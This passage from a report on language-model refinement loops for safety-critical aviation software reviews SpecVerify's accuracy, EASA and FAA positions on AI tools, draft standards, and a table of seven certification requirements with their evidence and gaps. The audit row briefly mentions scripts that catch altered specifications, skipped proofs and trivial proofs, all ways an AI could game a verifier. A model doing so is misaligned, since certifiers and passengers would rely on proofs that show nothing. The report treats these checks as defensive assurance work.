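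SpecVerify reached the right verdict for 46.5 percent of the requirements, about the same as NASA's tool CoCoSim, with fewer false alarms. The models sometimes misread requirements, and the paper concludes that human monitoring remains critical. Newer models would probably do better, but a single accuracy figure would still be a poor basis for a safety decision, as the ESBMC survey points out, because missing a real violation is much worse than raising a false alarm.

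### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Recent regulatory work deals mostly with AI inside aircraft, not with AI that helps write their software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the clearest statement about tools in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This closely follows the existing rule in DO-178C and supports treating the model and the verifier differently. The paper describes EASA's approach but is not a binding rule.

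EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* reported in November 2025 that EASA's first proposal would provide guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its AI concept paper.

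The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) position on manufacturers' tools is less clear. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies to the agency's own employees and contractors. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), considers AI in uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. JDA Solutions, a consultancy that does not speak for the FAA, writes in *BWB and AI* that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers aircraft designs produced with AI. It expects the FAA to hold such designs to the existing safety requirements and not to accept AI output in place of engineering judgement.

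Standards bodies are working on the question. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, noted in June that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also listed an end-of-2026 due date for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for aeronautical products that contain AI. Other slides from the ELISA (2026) workshop warn that probabilistic AI results do not really fit a qualification process that expects predictable tools, and conclude that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

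So a manufacturer that wants to use a refinement loop today has to work within the existing rules and agree on the details with its certification authority, as Airbus did for unit proof.

### Seven requirements and the evidence for them

Of the pipelines described so far, FORGE comes closest to producing the evidence that certification needs. Wei and colleagues describe it as a step towards an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is safe) rather than a certification. Certification would also need evidence about the development process, qualified tools, validated requirements, independence, configuration management and a review of the assurance case.

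The experiments also do not show whether the method works more widely. All three controllers react to events and fit the same modelling framework, and FORGE does not yet support probabilistic requirements or systems that mix discrete modes with continuous physical behaviour.

The table lists what a team should be able to show before relying on a refinement loop for safety-critical software. All seven requirements apply to loops used in development. A loop that runs in a live system also needs the fallback described in the fourth row.

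| Requirement | Evidence that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Validated specification | Zrelli and colleagues found gaps in a drone's requirements before coding. SpecVerify produces descriptions that people can check. | Reliable translation by language models. FORGE's evidence does not include validation of the requirements. |
| Sound and qualified checker | Airbus qualified Caveat. Independent kernels can replay Lean proofs. | A qualified, frozen version of ESBMC. For FORGE, proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the Java code, and qualification of the whole chain. |
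| Audit for assumptions | Existing scripts detect altered specifications and commands that skip a proof. | Qualification of those scripts, and a written justification for each remaining assumption. FORGE's audit for trivial proofs looks for only two known patterns. |
| Bounded resources with a defined failure state | A limit on rounds and on the time for each call guarantees that a run ends. | For live systems, a measured chance of missing the deadline and a verified fallback. In FORGE, a person still starts each run and reviews the result. |
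| Reproducible records | FORGE's developers published the code, verifier feedback and run records, with a script that repeats the checks on the final programs. | Configuration management that lasts as long as the product. One part of FORGE's Isabelle setup is available only on request. |
| Traceability | FORGE links each requirement to the Java code and the verification results. Zrelli and colleagues linked system requirements to software requirements. | Proof that the links are right. FORGE's check finds requirements without code, but not code that implements a requirement incorrectly. Turning results into a form that auditors accept still takes considerable expert work, according to the ESBMC survey. |
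| Independent review | In the drone project, someone who had not drafted the requirements reviewed them against a checklist. | Independent review of FORGE's requirements and assurance case. Evidence that a second language model would catch the first one's misunderstandings. |
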